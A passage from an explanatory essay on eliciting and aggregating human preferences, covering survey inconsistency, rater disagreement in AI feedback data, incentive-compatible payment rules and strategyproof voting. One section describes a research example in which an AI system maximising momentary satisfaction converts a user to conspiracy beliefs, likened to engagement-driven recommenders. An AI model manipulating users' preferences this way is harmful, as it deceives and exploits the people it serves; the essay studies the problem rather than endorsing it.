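The analysis covered the 52 participants, out of 82, who gave at least 300 answers. On three easy pairs, average stability was above 99%. On three controversial pairs it was between 86% and 88%, so participants gave their less common answer 12–14% of the time. The paper's abstract gives a wider range of 10–18% across both studies. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

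These figures understate how often a second survey would contradict the first. If someone favours patient A 86% of the time, she could choose A and then B, or B and then A, so the probability that two of her answers differ is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. Some participants were more consistent than others, and allowing for this lowers the average probability to about 20%. Most surveys of this kind ask each question only once, so they can't detect these contradictions.

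Carelessness doesn't seem to be the cause. Excluding quick answers made no significant difference to stability, and on the controversial pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones (for one pair, an average of 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1). Participants also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time.

Close calls are a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers and found that participants answered less consistently when the model gave the two patients similar scores. This result is partly circular, since the scores were fitted to answers that included the inconsistent ones. The researchers also found that models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions, which suggests that some participants changed how they weighed the features.

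### What disagreement between raters means

AI developers face the same problem when they collect judgements of language models' responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) reported a mismatch between ratings, where people score each response separately, and rankings, where they compare responses directly. As with the gambles, a developer who uses only one of these methods wouldn't notice the mismatch.

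Disagreement between raters is also hard to interpret. In preference datasets, it often reflects vague tasks, differences in style or a model's refusal to answer, not just rater mistakes, according to a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues cited in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026).

Suppose raters split 50–50 between responses A and B, and the developer has one anonymous answer from each rater. Every rater might be undecided and answer at random, in which case the developer might average out the randomness. Half might firmly prefer A and half B, in which case the developer might offer different responses to different users. Or nobody might have a preference, but they had to pick one anyway, in which case the developer might ask a better question. Saravanan and colleagues use the indistinguishability argument common in this field to prove that the answers alone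 can't distinguish these cases. Even in a 70–30 split, up to 60% of the answers could come from people who had no preference.

Two additional kinds of data resolve the ambiguity. One is an option to decline to choose, which directly shows how often people have no preference to report. The other is repeated questions to the same rater. Score A as 1 and B as −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their long-run average answers. This τ measures lasting disagreement and has nothing to do with the tolerance for dishonesty. Then

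chance that two raters disagree − chance that one rater disagrees with herself = τ/2

Participants split 53–47 on one of the controversial kidney pairs, so two people picked at random would disagree about 50% of the time. One person asked twice would choose differently about 20% of the time. The difference is 0.3, so τ is about 0.6, out of a maximum of almost 1. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with different lasting views. The study can't show how many people had no preference, because participants had to choose a patient.

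Letting raters decline to choose lumps together ties, refusals and options they can't compare. A rater who remembers her first answer may repeat it and appear more certain than she is. The formula also counts a real change of view between the two questions as noise.

The method may also need a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to sort the disagreement on a single question correctly with 95% confidence, and each relevant quantity is at least 0.1 from the cut-off. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee is met with about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with an option to decline, though fewer may be enough. Their simulations used 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds, and only the combination of all three reliably identified the right response. They have not tested the method on real raters.

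### A fixed preference behind noisy answers

The evidence so far fits more than one account of what people are reporting. The most familiar is that Ana has a fixed preference and her answers are noisy measurements of it. On this account, "approximate" still means probably within ε of the truth, and repeating questions brings the estimate closer to her preference.

Repetition helps less if the preference itself varies. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated both cases. In one, the person had fixed weights and made more errors when two options were close. The program still learned faster from carefully chosen questions than from random ones. In the other, the person's weights varied, and choosing questions carefully helped only if the variation was small. When a person whose judgments depended on many features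 changed her values drastically after the first few questions, carefully chosen questions were no better than random ones and sometimes worse, because the program still relied on her old answers.

### Preferences constructed when the question is asked

On another account, people often have no ready-made preference for a question to measure. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They suggest modelling a decision in three steps: a person evaluates the options by each value that matters to her, weighs those evaluations against one another where she can, and then decides. On this view, the values may be stable even though the weighing depends on context.

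If this account is right, we should expect preference reversals. Asking people for a price draws their attention to money, while asking them to choose makes it easier to compare the odds. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his assessment of the long shot changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

A person may also be unable to weigh two options against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find neither better and yet not regard them as equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better job abroad, should decide the choice, but it may not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real preferences and conclude that a utility function can at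 best approximate what a person prefers.

A smaller ε doesn't help here, because there is no exact number for the estimate to approach. The student who priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at up to 650 also made choices that imply the long shot was worth less than 400 to him. A program could report a range of values that covers both answers, and act only when the same action is best for every value in the range. It could also leave some pairs of options unranked. A developer could still measure accuracy precisely for one fixed way of asking, but the result would apply only to that way.

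How much this matters depends on the task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, but they object to treating such a function as a full account of what someone values.

### Preferences that a system can change

Preferences may also change over time, and an AI system can influence how. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Even if the assistant had an exact description of both preferences, it might still be unclear which one it should follow.

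Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the reward function change along with the situation. In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He objects at first, so the first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is worth 100. Over five days the total is

−100 + 4 × 100 = 300

A system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement have a similar objective.

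A system that uses Bob's initial preferences leaves him alone if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, it keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for such cases. Each either encouraged influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the system could do nothing in many situations.

An estimate of a changing preference can be accurate only for a particular time. A low error no longer guarantees success, because a system can reduce the error by changing Bob's preference. To say that the system approximately serves him, developers would need to specify which of his preferences count, how far the system's policy may fall short by that standard, and how much it may influence him. More data about Bob can't settle which of his preferences count. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same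 mathematics can describe a different story in which the influence seems welcome.

### The case for a true preference

Someone who believes in true preferences can accept much of this evidence. Reversals mostly disappeared when Loomes and Pogrebna used repeated choices instead of stated prices, so they may show only that people are bad at naming prices. In the kidney study, people almost always gave the same answer when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, and wavered when the two were close. If the options really are nearly equal by a person's own standards, choosing the wrong one is only a small mistake.

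A stronger argument is that we need some standard beyond people's current choices to call anything a mistake or manipulation. If Bob's preferences are just whatever he wants now, the system that converted him has done nothing wrong by his present standards. Defenders of a true preference can say it is what he would want if he were well informed and had thought carefully. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar attraction in models that treat people as reasoning sensibly with limited time and attention, because such models connect a person's preferences with what she would do if she were more thoughtful.

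The interviews with the gamblers partly support this reply, since nine of the eleven students revised their answers after someone explained the inconsistency. But when a student resisted, the interviewer pressed harder, so the new answers could reflect either better thinking or pressure. The same doubt applies to an AI system that helps people reflect, because its choice of arguments and information may affect what they conclude. The case for a true preference is therefore strongest where people reach the same view by different routes, as they seem to on the easy kidney pairs. It is weakest for hard moral choices and for conflicts like the emigrant's, where careful thought may not lead to a single answer.

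## Paying one person to answer truthfully

Even if Ana has a definite price in mind, she may have a reason not to name it. Suppose a buyer asks her the lowest price she would accept for a concert ticket and will pay whatever she says. She should then name a price higher than the ticket is worth to her. Economists try to design payment rules under which the truth is her best answer.

### A price she can't influence

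The standard rule for a single price comes from *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* by Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1964). Ana states the lowest price she would accept, and a computer then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as her price, she sells the ticket for the amount offered. Otherwise she keeps it. Her answer affects whether she sells but not how much she gets if she does.

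Say the ticket is worth $6 to her and the offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If she states $7, her exaggeration matters only when the offer is between $6 and $7. She then keeps a ticket worth $6 when she could have had $6.50 on average. This happens one time in ten, so the exaggeration costs her 0.1 × $0.50 = $0.05. In general, overstating by d costs

(d/10) × (d/2) = d²/20

Understating by d costs the same, because she sometimes sells for too little.

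The procedure is strictly incentive compatible, but the incentive is weak near the truth. An error of $1 costs Ana five cents, less than 1% of the $6.80 she can expect if she answers truthfully. An error of 10 cents costs her a twentieth of a cent. If she ignores losses smaller than τ dollars, her stated price can be off by as much as √(20τ) dollars. Drichoutis, Palma and Feldman (2024), in *Incentives and Payment Mechanisms in Preference Elicitation*, credit Harrison (1989) with showing that bids in auction experiments can look far from the theoretical prediction even though the bidders lose very little.

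Narrowing the range of offers strengthens the incentive. If offers run only from $5 to $7, an error of $1 costs 25 cents. But the experimenter would need to know roughly what the ticket is worth to Ana before asking. If he used an earlier answer of hers to set the range, she would have a reason to inflate that answer.

### When people distort probabilities

If Ana states an honest price, she gets whichever she prefers of the ticket and the money, whatever the offer turns out to be. When the thing for sale is itself a gamble, this isn't always enough to make honesty her best choice. The argument then also needs the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that if Ana prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y when the other 90% is the same in both cases.

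Suppose Farid takes money at face value but treats a chance p of winning as if it were p². This is a simple case of Yaari's dual theory (1987), an alternative to expected utility. A coin toss for $10 is worth 0.5² × $10 = $2.50 to him, so he would rather have $3 for certain. To value a lottery with several possible results, he squares his chance of getting at least $1, at least $2, and so on, then adds up the squares.

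Farid now has to state a selling price, s, for the coin toss, with offers again drawn evenly from $0 to $10. He ends up with nothing only if he keeps the toss and loses it, which has a chance of s/20. Adding up the dollars, stating s is worth

s(1 − s/20)² + (10/3) × [(1 − s/20)³ − (s/20)³]

This comes to $4.14 if he honestly states $2.50, but it peaks at $4.24 if he states $3.82. On its own, the toss raises his chance of winning a large sum from zero to a half, which he counts as only a quarter. In the procedure, he already has some chance of a high offer, and he gives an increase more weight when his chance is already good.

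If Farid had to sell a guaranteed $3 by the same procedure, he would state $3. He therefore states a higher price for the coin toss than for the guaranteed $3, even though he would choose the $3 over the toss. This is the usual kind of preference reversal, yet his preferences are complete and transitive, and he has made no mistake.

Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, prove that this problem is general. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that a person likes exactly as much as the gamble. They show that the experimental design behind much of the evidence on reversals elicits certainty equivalents if and only if the person's preferences are linear in probabilities, as in expected utility theory. Suppose a person's preferences violate independence but are complete, transitive and continuous, and the person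 responds sensibly to better odds and treats a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery. Then at least one pair of gambles will have selling prices in the wrong order.

An experimenter therefore has to assume something about a person's preferences before this procedure can measure them. More data wouldn't correct Farid's price, because $3.82 is his best answer. But the error is small if his preferences are close to expected utility. If he treated a probability p as p^1.1, the toss would be worth $4.67 to him and he would state $4.89.

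In an earlier working paper, *Preference Reversal and the Theory of Choice Under Risk* (1984), Karni and Safra claimed that no experiment could overcome the difficulty. In the published abstract, they claim only that a more general class of experiments is also vulnerable.

Their argument shows that reversals needn't mean people's preferences are inconsistent. But it can't explain all the reversals, since some of the first experiments used imaginary gambles and no payment rule. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, looked for inconsistency without asking for prices. They gave 200 people choices between pairs of options. Three of the options were a 30% chance of £18, a 60% chance of £8, and £4 for certain. Some people's choices among these formed a cycle. They chose the £8 gamble over the £18 one, the sure £4 over the £8 gamble,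 and the £18 gamble over the sure £4.

Ninety-eight people produced such cycles only in the direction that corresponds to the usual preference reversal, and 19 only in the other. If the cycles were only slips, they should be equally common in both directions. This imbalance supports regret theory, which two of the researchers had already proposed as an explanation of preference reversals. In that theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the other option, and this can make their preferences intransitive.

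### Paying for one choice out of many

Experimenters usually want to ask more than one question, but paying for every answer is expensive, and winnings from one question may affect how people answer the next. A common solution is random problem selection, in which the experimenter collects all the answers, picks one question at random and gives the person what she chose for that question.

This method can elicit a complete ranking. Ana ranks Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, the experimenter draws two of them at random, and she wins a trip to the one she ranked higher. If she gives a false ranking, she gets the city she likes less for at least one of the three possible pairs, and she never gets a better city than she would have by ranking truthfully.

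The guarantee depends on Ana treating each question separately. Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt, in *Paradoxes and Mechanisms for Choice under Risk*, show how it can fail when she doesn't. Take someone who counts a chance p as p^0.9 and has to choose between $30 and a coin toss for $55. The toss is worth $29.47 to him, so he chooses the $30. Now suppose he faces this choice twice, and a coin decides which answer counts. If he takes the money once and the toss once, he has a 25% chance of $55 and a 50% chance of $30. This combination is worth

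30 × 0.75^0.9 + 25 × 0.25^0.9 = $30.34

He values this more than $30 for certain, so he gives one false answer. Lying benefits him because he combines the coin that selects the question and the toss itself into a single lottery. If he considered each question on its own, he would answer both truthfully.

### Why "is this your favourite?" is hard to pay for

Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021), in *Constrained preference elicitation*, show that an experimenter who can elicit a full ranking cannot always elicit only partial information about it.

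Suppose a travel agent wants to know only whether Cardiff is Ana's favourite of the three cities. He could give her a trip to Cardiff if she says yes, but it isn't clear what to give her if she says no. If he offers a coin toss between Amsterdam and Bangkok, a customer who values Bangkok at 1, Cardiff at 0.6 and Amsterdam at 0 would falsely say yes, because the toss is worth only 0.5 to her.

No other prize solves the problem. Take a customer who ranks Bangkok first, Cardiff second and Amsterdam last. To ensure that she does better by saying "no", whatever her attitude to risk, the agent must give "no" at least as high a chance of Bangkok as "yes", and no higher a chance of Amsterdam. For a customer who ranks Amsterdam first and Bangkok last, the same reasoning applies with the two cities swapped. The agent can meet both customers' conditions only if "yes" and "no" give equal chances of Bangkok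 and equal chances of Amsterdam, and therefore equal chances of Cardiff. Both answers then lead to the same lottery, so nobody has a strict reason to tell the truth.

Azrieli and colleagues' main theorem covers an experimenter who assumes nothing about how people judge the probabilities in his random draw. He can make truth-telling strictly best exactly when the information he wants amounts to the person's favourite item on each menu in some list. To see why, take any payment rule that works and fix the result of the draw. The trips Ana could get by changing her answer form a menu. A truthful answer must give her the trip she likes best on that menu, or she could gain by lying, so it reveals her choice from the menu for each result of the draw. It can't reveal anything more, because two customers who would choose the same from every menu get the same trips and have no strict reason to answer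 differently.

The question "Is Cardiff your favourite?" doesn't correspond to any list of menus. For example, if the menu is Cardiff or Bangkok, customers who like Amsterdam best would choose differently depending on their second choice, but the agent wants them all to answer "no".

| What the agent wants to know | Can he make the truth strictly best? |
|---|---|
| The full ranking | Yes, by paying for one pair at random |
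| The favourite city | Yes, by giving her the city she names |
| Whether she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok | Yes, by giving her the one she picks |
| Whether Cardiff is her favourite | No |
| The least favourite city | Only if she trusts that a random draw is exactly even |

To learn which city Ana likes least, the agent asks her to name it, then picks one of the other two at random with equal odds. Ana loses by naming the wrong city, because she swaps a chance of a city she likes more for a chance of the one she likes least. But suppose she suspects that the draw is slightly biased, so that an honest answer gives her favourite city a 49% chance and naming the middle city instead gives it 51%. If she values her favourite at 1 and her least favourite at 0, she gains by lying when she values the middle city at less than about 0.04. The method is no longer exact, but with so small a bias she misreports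 her least favourite only when she likes the middle city almost as little.

Allowing a small gain from lying doesn't help with the question about Cardiff. If the agent pays a flat fee, the person receives the same amount whether they answer truthfully, lie or answer carelessly. The procedure therefore meets the tolerance τ = 0 without giving them a financial reason to tell the truth.

The agent has to collect more information than he wants or change the question. He can ask for Ana's favourite city and ignore the difference between Amsterdam and Bangkok, although Azrieli and colleagues point out that customers worried about privacy may not trust him to ignore it. Economists who want to test whether someone's preferences satisfy an axiom face the same problem, because for most axioms of interest, no payment scheme can make a truthful yes or no strictly better for the person than a false one.

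*Minimal Experiments* (Healy and Leo, 2022) provides a method for finding the smallest set of menus that reveals what an experimenter wants to know. For example, an experimenter might want a rough idea of how likely Ana thinks rain is. He can let her choose between $10 if it rains, $10 if it doesn't, and a 60% chance of $10. If she maximises her chance of winning, her choice shows whether she puts the probability of rain above 60%, below 40% or in between. Fifty such menus, with different chances in the third option, show her belief to the nearest percentage point, compared with a hundred if each menu has only two options. Coarser information takes fewer menus here because the experimenter chose categories that match menus.

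### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Random problem selection also relies on Ana being unable to influence which questions she gets. Halving finds a price in very few questions when people are honest, but it lets Ana influence the questions because each answer determines the next one.

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, study this problem. In a version of one of their examples, Ana holds a lottery ticket with a three-in-eight chance of $80, and she cares only about averages, so it is worth $30 to her. A program wants to find this value on a list of seven sums, from $10 to $70 in steps of $10. If she is honest, it offers $40, which she takes, then $20, which she refuses, then $30, which she accepts because she is indifferent. The program then carries out one of the three choices at random, which is worth

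(40 + 30 + 30)/3 = $33.33

If she pretends that the ticket is worth $50, she refuses $40, accepts $60 and then accepts $50. Her choices are now worth

(30 + 60 + 50)/3 = $46.67

The lie makes the program offer her more money. Echenique and Prasad solve this by basing the payment only on where the search ends. If it ends at $40, Ana gets $40 with some probability and otherwise plays the ticket. The probability of getting the money falls steeply as the sum rises, so she doesn't gain by exaggerating a lot.

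Ana still exaggerates her value under this rule, but predictably. If her true value is on the list, she reports the next sum up, and the experimenter can correct for it. If her value falls between two sums, the correction leaves a range two steps wide. With steps of at most ε/2, the experimenter learns her value to within ε, using on the order of log(1/ε) questions. The experimenter needs to know enough about how people value money to predict the exaggeration.

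This method needs few questions, but people with high values would have almost no reason to work out their best answer, because their chance of getting the money is so small. Ana gains $10 if she exaggerates by one step and gets the money, and $20 if she exaggerates by two. For one step to be her best lie, her chance of getting the money must more than halve with each step up the list. Even on this short list, someone who reports $70 has less than a 1 in 32 chance. With steps of $1, the chance at the top of the list would be less than 1 in 10²³. Echenique and Prasad's proof requires the chance to fall even faster.

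If Ana maximises expected utility, a simpler rule also removes the incentive to lie. The program can still search by halving, but it draws the question it pays for from all seven sums, including those it never offered, and infers the missing answers from the ones she gave. Her answers then don't affect which offers are in the draw. Answering truthfully is worth $44.29 to her on average, compared with $42.86 if she pretends that the ticket is worth $50. This is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure with the price inferred from her choices, so she again loses little if her answers are only slightly untruthful.

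### Learning beliefs with a limit on the gain from lying

Preferences between bets also depend on beliefs, which Echenique and Prasad aim to learn in the same way. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how likely Ana thinks rain, snow and sunshine are tomorrow. If he ran a separate search for each kind of weather and paid her according to her last choice, Ana would answer as though the last kind of weather were almost certain, because this gets her a better final offer.

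Their alternative matches every possible belief with a package of payments. The payment for each outcome is its probability divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. If Ana's belief is 60% rain, 30% snow and 10% sunshine, the package pays 0.88 if it rains, 0.44 if it snows and 0.15 if the sun shines. She expects 0.68 from this package, more than from any other belief's package. For example, she would expect 0.64 from the package for 80% rain, 10% snow and 10% sunshine.

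The program repeatedly picks two beliefs that fit Ana's answers so far and asks her to choose between their packages. Each choice rules out some beliefs, and at the end she keeps the last package she chose. The best package she could get is the one for her own belief. Honest answers lead her to one very close to it, so a lie can gain her at most the small difference between the two.

For n possible events, Echenique and Prasad prove that the program needs on the order of

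n^(3/2) × log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions. With high probability, it then learns an honest person's belief to within ε, and no strategy gains more than τ over honesty. Reducing the permitted gain a hundredfold adds only a fixed number of questions. With three events and ε = 0.01, their proof already limits the gain to about 0.00002, when the packages pay up to 1.

A small τ alone doesn't keep Ana's answers close to the truth, so Echenique and Prasad prove separately that, with modestly more questions, the program almost certainly ends within ε of the true belief of anyone who plays their most profitable strategy. This result covers people who lie for any advantage, however small, but not people who answer carelessly because so little is at stake.

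They also describe a procedure that makes honesty the unique best response for many kinds of preferences. The procedure goes through a fine grid of possible preferences, offers the option that suits each one best, and lets the person keep her favourite so far. The number of questions grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the procedure quickly becomes impractical. For beliefs, accepting a small gain from lying avoids this exponential growth.

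### Do payment schemes change the answers?

Drichoutis and colleagues tested payment rules using a card with a fixed cash value. They gave each of 2,575 people online a card that the experimenters would exchange for either $1 or $3, and asked for their selling prices using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. The honest price for a $1 card is $1. This is the best answer whatever the offer or the person's attitude to risk, so Karni and Safra's objection doesn't apply.

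Only 15.5% of the stated prices were exactly right, and 31% were within 10% of the card's value. On average, prices were off by about half the card's value. Participants had seen worked examples and had to correct any wrong answers to comprehension questions before continuing.

Stronger payment incentives had no clear effect on the errors. Some participants were certain to be paid, others had a 50%, 1% or 0.2% chance, and others knew that the payments were imaginary. Some were paid for one randomly chosen task and others for all six. People did better with the $3 card and worse when offers could go up to $6 instead of $4. A wider range reduces the expected loss from a given error, so this result fits the explanation that the incentive is weak near the truthful price. But weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, because people whose payments were real did no better than people whose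 payments were imaginary. Many participants may not have seen why the honest price was best, even after the training.

In a second experiment, participants competed to sell their cards in an auction where the winner received the second-lowest price. About 20% of their asking prices were exactly right, and 43% were within 10% of the right price. In theory, honesty is the best strategy in both procedures, so this improvement must come from how people understood or approached the task.

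For choices between gambles, the evidence conflicts. Cox and colleagues gave different groups the same choices, such as $6 for certain or an 80% chance of $10. They paid some groups for every choice and others for one choice picked at random. In another group, each person made only one choice. The groups differed substantially in how willing they seemed to take risks, which suggests that people don't treat each question separately.

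Drichoutis and colleagues repeated part of this work and found smaller effects. The payment scheme made no difference when one option was a sure sum. When both options were risky, people chose the safer one more often if every choice counted. An experimenter who offers only risky options could therefore mistake an effect of the payment scheme for a person's attitude to risk.

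## When several people share one outcome

A payment rule can make honesty Ana's best choice when her answers affect only what she receives. But people who rate a language model's responses all get the same model, and each may want to shift it toward their own preferences.

Suppose a developer asks two raters how cautious a model should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Ana wants the result to be 6, and Ben reports 2. If Ana reports 6, the average is 4. If she reports 10, the average is 6. If Ben wants the result to be 2 and expects Ana to report 10, he will report 0, which lowers the average to 5. The developer then has reports of 10 and 0 from raters who want 6 and 2.

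A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by lying, whatever the others report. Averaging and nearly all other rules fail this test.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In 1973 and 1975, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that take a ranking of the alternatives from each voter and return a single winner without using chance. If voters may have any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, the only strategyproof rules are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking alone decides the winner.

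Mossel and Rácz (2011) point out in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* that a rule with only two possible winners is strategyproof as long as moving an alternative up a ballot never makes it lose. Majority voting between two options meets this condition.

With more options, a person can gain by lying even under a sensible rule. Ana and two friends choose a trip from four cities using the Borda count, which gives the top city on each ballot 3 points and the others 2, 1 and 0 in order. Ana ranks them Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, Dublin. Both friends rank them Amsterdam, Bangkok, Dublin, Cardiff. Amsterdam wins with 7 points, and Bangkok is second with 6. If Ana instead submits Bangkok, Cardiff, Dublin, Amsterdam, then Bangkok gets 7 points and Amsterdam 6, so she gets her second choice instead of her third. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*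 (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Siththaranjan and colleagues that standard RLHF implicitly combines people's preferences by the Borda count.

A proof of the theorem for two voters, Ana and Ben, uses menus. With Ana's ballot fixed, Ben's menu is the set of cities he could make win by changing his own ballot. If the rule is strategyproof, Ben must always get his favorite city on this menu, because otherwise he could do better by lying.

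Ana's favourite city is always on Ben's menu. Suppose it is Cardiff. Some pair of ballots makes Cardiff win. If Ben casts his ballot from that pair, Ana could make Cardiff win by casting hers, so her honest ballot must make it win too. A city therefore wins whenever both of them put it first. A similar argument shows that Ben's menu depends only on which city Ana puts first.

Now suppose when Ana puts Cardiff first, Ben's menu contains Cardiff and Bangkok but not Amsterdam. Suppose also that Ana ranks the cities Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok, and Ben ranks them Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff. Bangkok wins because Ben prefers it to Cardiff, but it is Ana's last choice. If Ana had put Amsterdam first, they would have agreed on it and it would have won, so she gains by lying. Such a menu is therefore impossible, and Ben's menu must contain either Ana's favourite alone or every city that can win.

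The rule can't switch between these two kinds of menu either. Suppose Ben's menu is only Cardiff when Ana puts Cardiff first, but contains every city when she puts Bangkok first. If Ana ranks the cities Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam and Ben wants Amsterdam, she gets Amsterdam by reporting her ranking honestly, but Cardiff by claiming that Cardiff is her favourite. So either Ana always gets her favourite or Ben always gets his. The result extends to more voters by induction.

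Gibbard's own theorem is broader because it applies to scores, approvals and any other kind of message, not just rankings. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody can dictate the result, then for some preferences, someone has no action that is best whatever the others do. In 1978 he extended the result to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over simpler rules, each depending on only one person or having only two possible outcomes.

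### Narrower problems in which honesty is safe

The theorem assumes that people may have any preferences over the outcomes. Raters choosing a level of caution probably have a narrower range of preferences. Each may have one ideal level and like the result less the further it moves from that level in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and when all raters have them, choosing the median of their reported ideal levels is strategyproof.

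Suppose three raters want 2, 6 and 9, so the median is 6. The rater who wants 9 can't raise the median by reporting 10, and she would lower it by reporting anything below 6. Similarly, the rater who wants 2 can't lower it, and the rater who wants 6 already has her ideal. Exaggeration doesn't help because the median depends on which side of it each report falls, not on how far away the report is. For the same reason, a developer who uses the median can't account for how extreme people's views are.

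The developer can also take a separate median for each of several qualities, such as caution and length, if a rater's ideal level of one doesn't depend on the levels of the others. Border and Jordan proved that if the rule must allow for even slight interactions between the qualities, any strategyproof rule that gives people their ideal when they all agree is a dictatorship. *Aggregation*, a chapter from Stanford's course on learning from human preferences, gives a reason to expect such interactions in AI training: a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm.

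Payments offer another way out. Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing a trip together, and their values in dollars are as follows.

| | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| Carla | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 100 | 60 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the loss she causes the others. Here it picks Cardiff. Without Ana, it would pick Bangkok, which is worth $70 to Ben and Carla together. Cardiff is worth only $10 to them, so Ana pays the $60 difference. Ben and Carla pay nothing, because Cardiff would still win if either one were absent.

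Ana comes out $40 ahead. If she had understated her value for Cardiff and let Bangkok win, she would have paid nothing and been only $30 ahead. In general, what she ends up with is

her value for the chosen option + the others' reported value for it − the best total the others could have had without her

Her report can't change the last term. The mechanism chooses the option with the largest reported total, so if she reports honestly, it maximises the sum of the other two terms for her. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which assumes that people can have any preferences over outcomes. Here the outcome includes the payments, and everyone prefers to pay less.

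VCG requires people to put a money value on each option, and it protects against only one false report at a time. If Ben and Carla both overstate their value for Bangkok by $100, Bangkok wins and neither pays anything, because it would still have won if either one's report were removed. Stanford also warns that one person could do this alone by using two identities, and that the payments may not suit the organiser's budget.

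A third option is for the organiser to draw one person at random and follow her wishes. This requires neither money nor restrictions on preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's report matters only when she is the one drawn. But the rule never picks a compromise that is nobody's first choice. Suppose ten friends each have a different favourite city, which they value at 1, and all put Bangkok second, at 0.9. They value every other city at 0. Going to Bangkok would give the group a total value of 9, while following a randomly drawn friend's wishes would give it a total of 1.

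### Reaching the goal with probability close to one

Economists have also studied virtual implementation, which means designing a procedure whose outcome matches a given goal with probability at least 1 − ε, for any ε above zero that the designer chooses. Matsushima (1988) and Abreu and Sen (1991) showed that this is possible for a wide range of goals if people's strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's strategy is best given what the others do.

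Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *Virtual Implementation in Iteratively Undominated Strategies*, criticise the literature on Nash equilibrium for relying on unnatural devices, such as games in which people compete to name the highest number. Their own procedures are finite. They prove that every goal can be virtually implemented when there are three or more people and preferences satisfy very weak restrictions. They assume finitely many possible combinations of preferences, and that the people all know one another's preferences but the designer doesn't.

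In a simplified version of their procedure, each person reports her own preferences once and then reports the whole group's preferences 1,000 times. With a small probability, the outcome depends only on what people reported about themselves, and is chosen so that honesty is strictly best. For example, the designer could pick one person and two options at random, and choose the option she ranked higher. The procedure splits the remaining probability into 1,000 equal slices, one for each group report, and in each slice applies the goal to the preferences that nearly everyone gave in that report. Whoever is first to contradict, in a group report, what people reported about themselves receives a small penalty.

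The penalty outweighs anything a person could gain by changing one slice, so nobody wants to lie about the first slice. Once everyone realises this, nobody wants to be the first to lie about the second, and so on through all 1,000. At each step, people discard a strategy if some alternative is better whatever the others might still do.

The designer gives up more than a small probability here. Abreu and Matsushima's procedure works because honesty only has to be best against people who reason in the same way and know each other's preferences. If honesty has to be best whatever the others do, some goals cannot be achieved even approximately, because Gibbard's 1978 theorem also covers rules that use chance. The ten friends, for example, could not be sure of getting close to Bangkok's total under every possible set of preferences.

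*Exact Implementation* (Abreu and Matsushima, 1994) shows that, under those assumptions, a designer who can also impose arbitrarily small fines can eliminate the remaining ε and reach any goal exactly. The proof uses a somewhat more demanding form of elimination, in which people also discard strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Real people may not reason through hundreds of steps. Glazer and Rosenthal objected to the repeated elimination of strategies, and Abreu and Matsushima (1992) replied in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal* that decision theorists accept this kind of logic elsewhere. Glazer and Perry (1994) later turned the procedure into a game in *Virtual Implementation In Backwards Induction*, where people move in turn and work backwards from the end to find their best moves. This may be easier to follow, but people still have to reason through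 a chain of steps.

When people know only their own preferences, approximation helps much less. According to Kunimoto and Serrano (2010), Abreu and Matsushima showed that incentive compatibility is then necessary for both exact and approximate implementation by repeated elimination. In *Virtual Bayesian Implementation*, Duggan (1997) found that incentive compatibility is also necessary, and almost sufficient, when people choose their best responses given their beliefs about one another. Raters who work separately for an AI developer are closer to this case, because they usually know little about each other's preferences.

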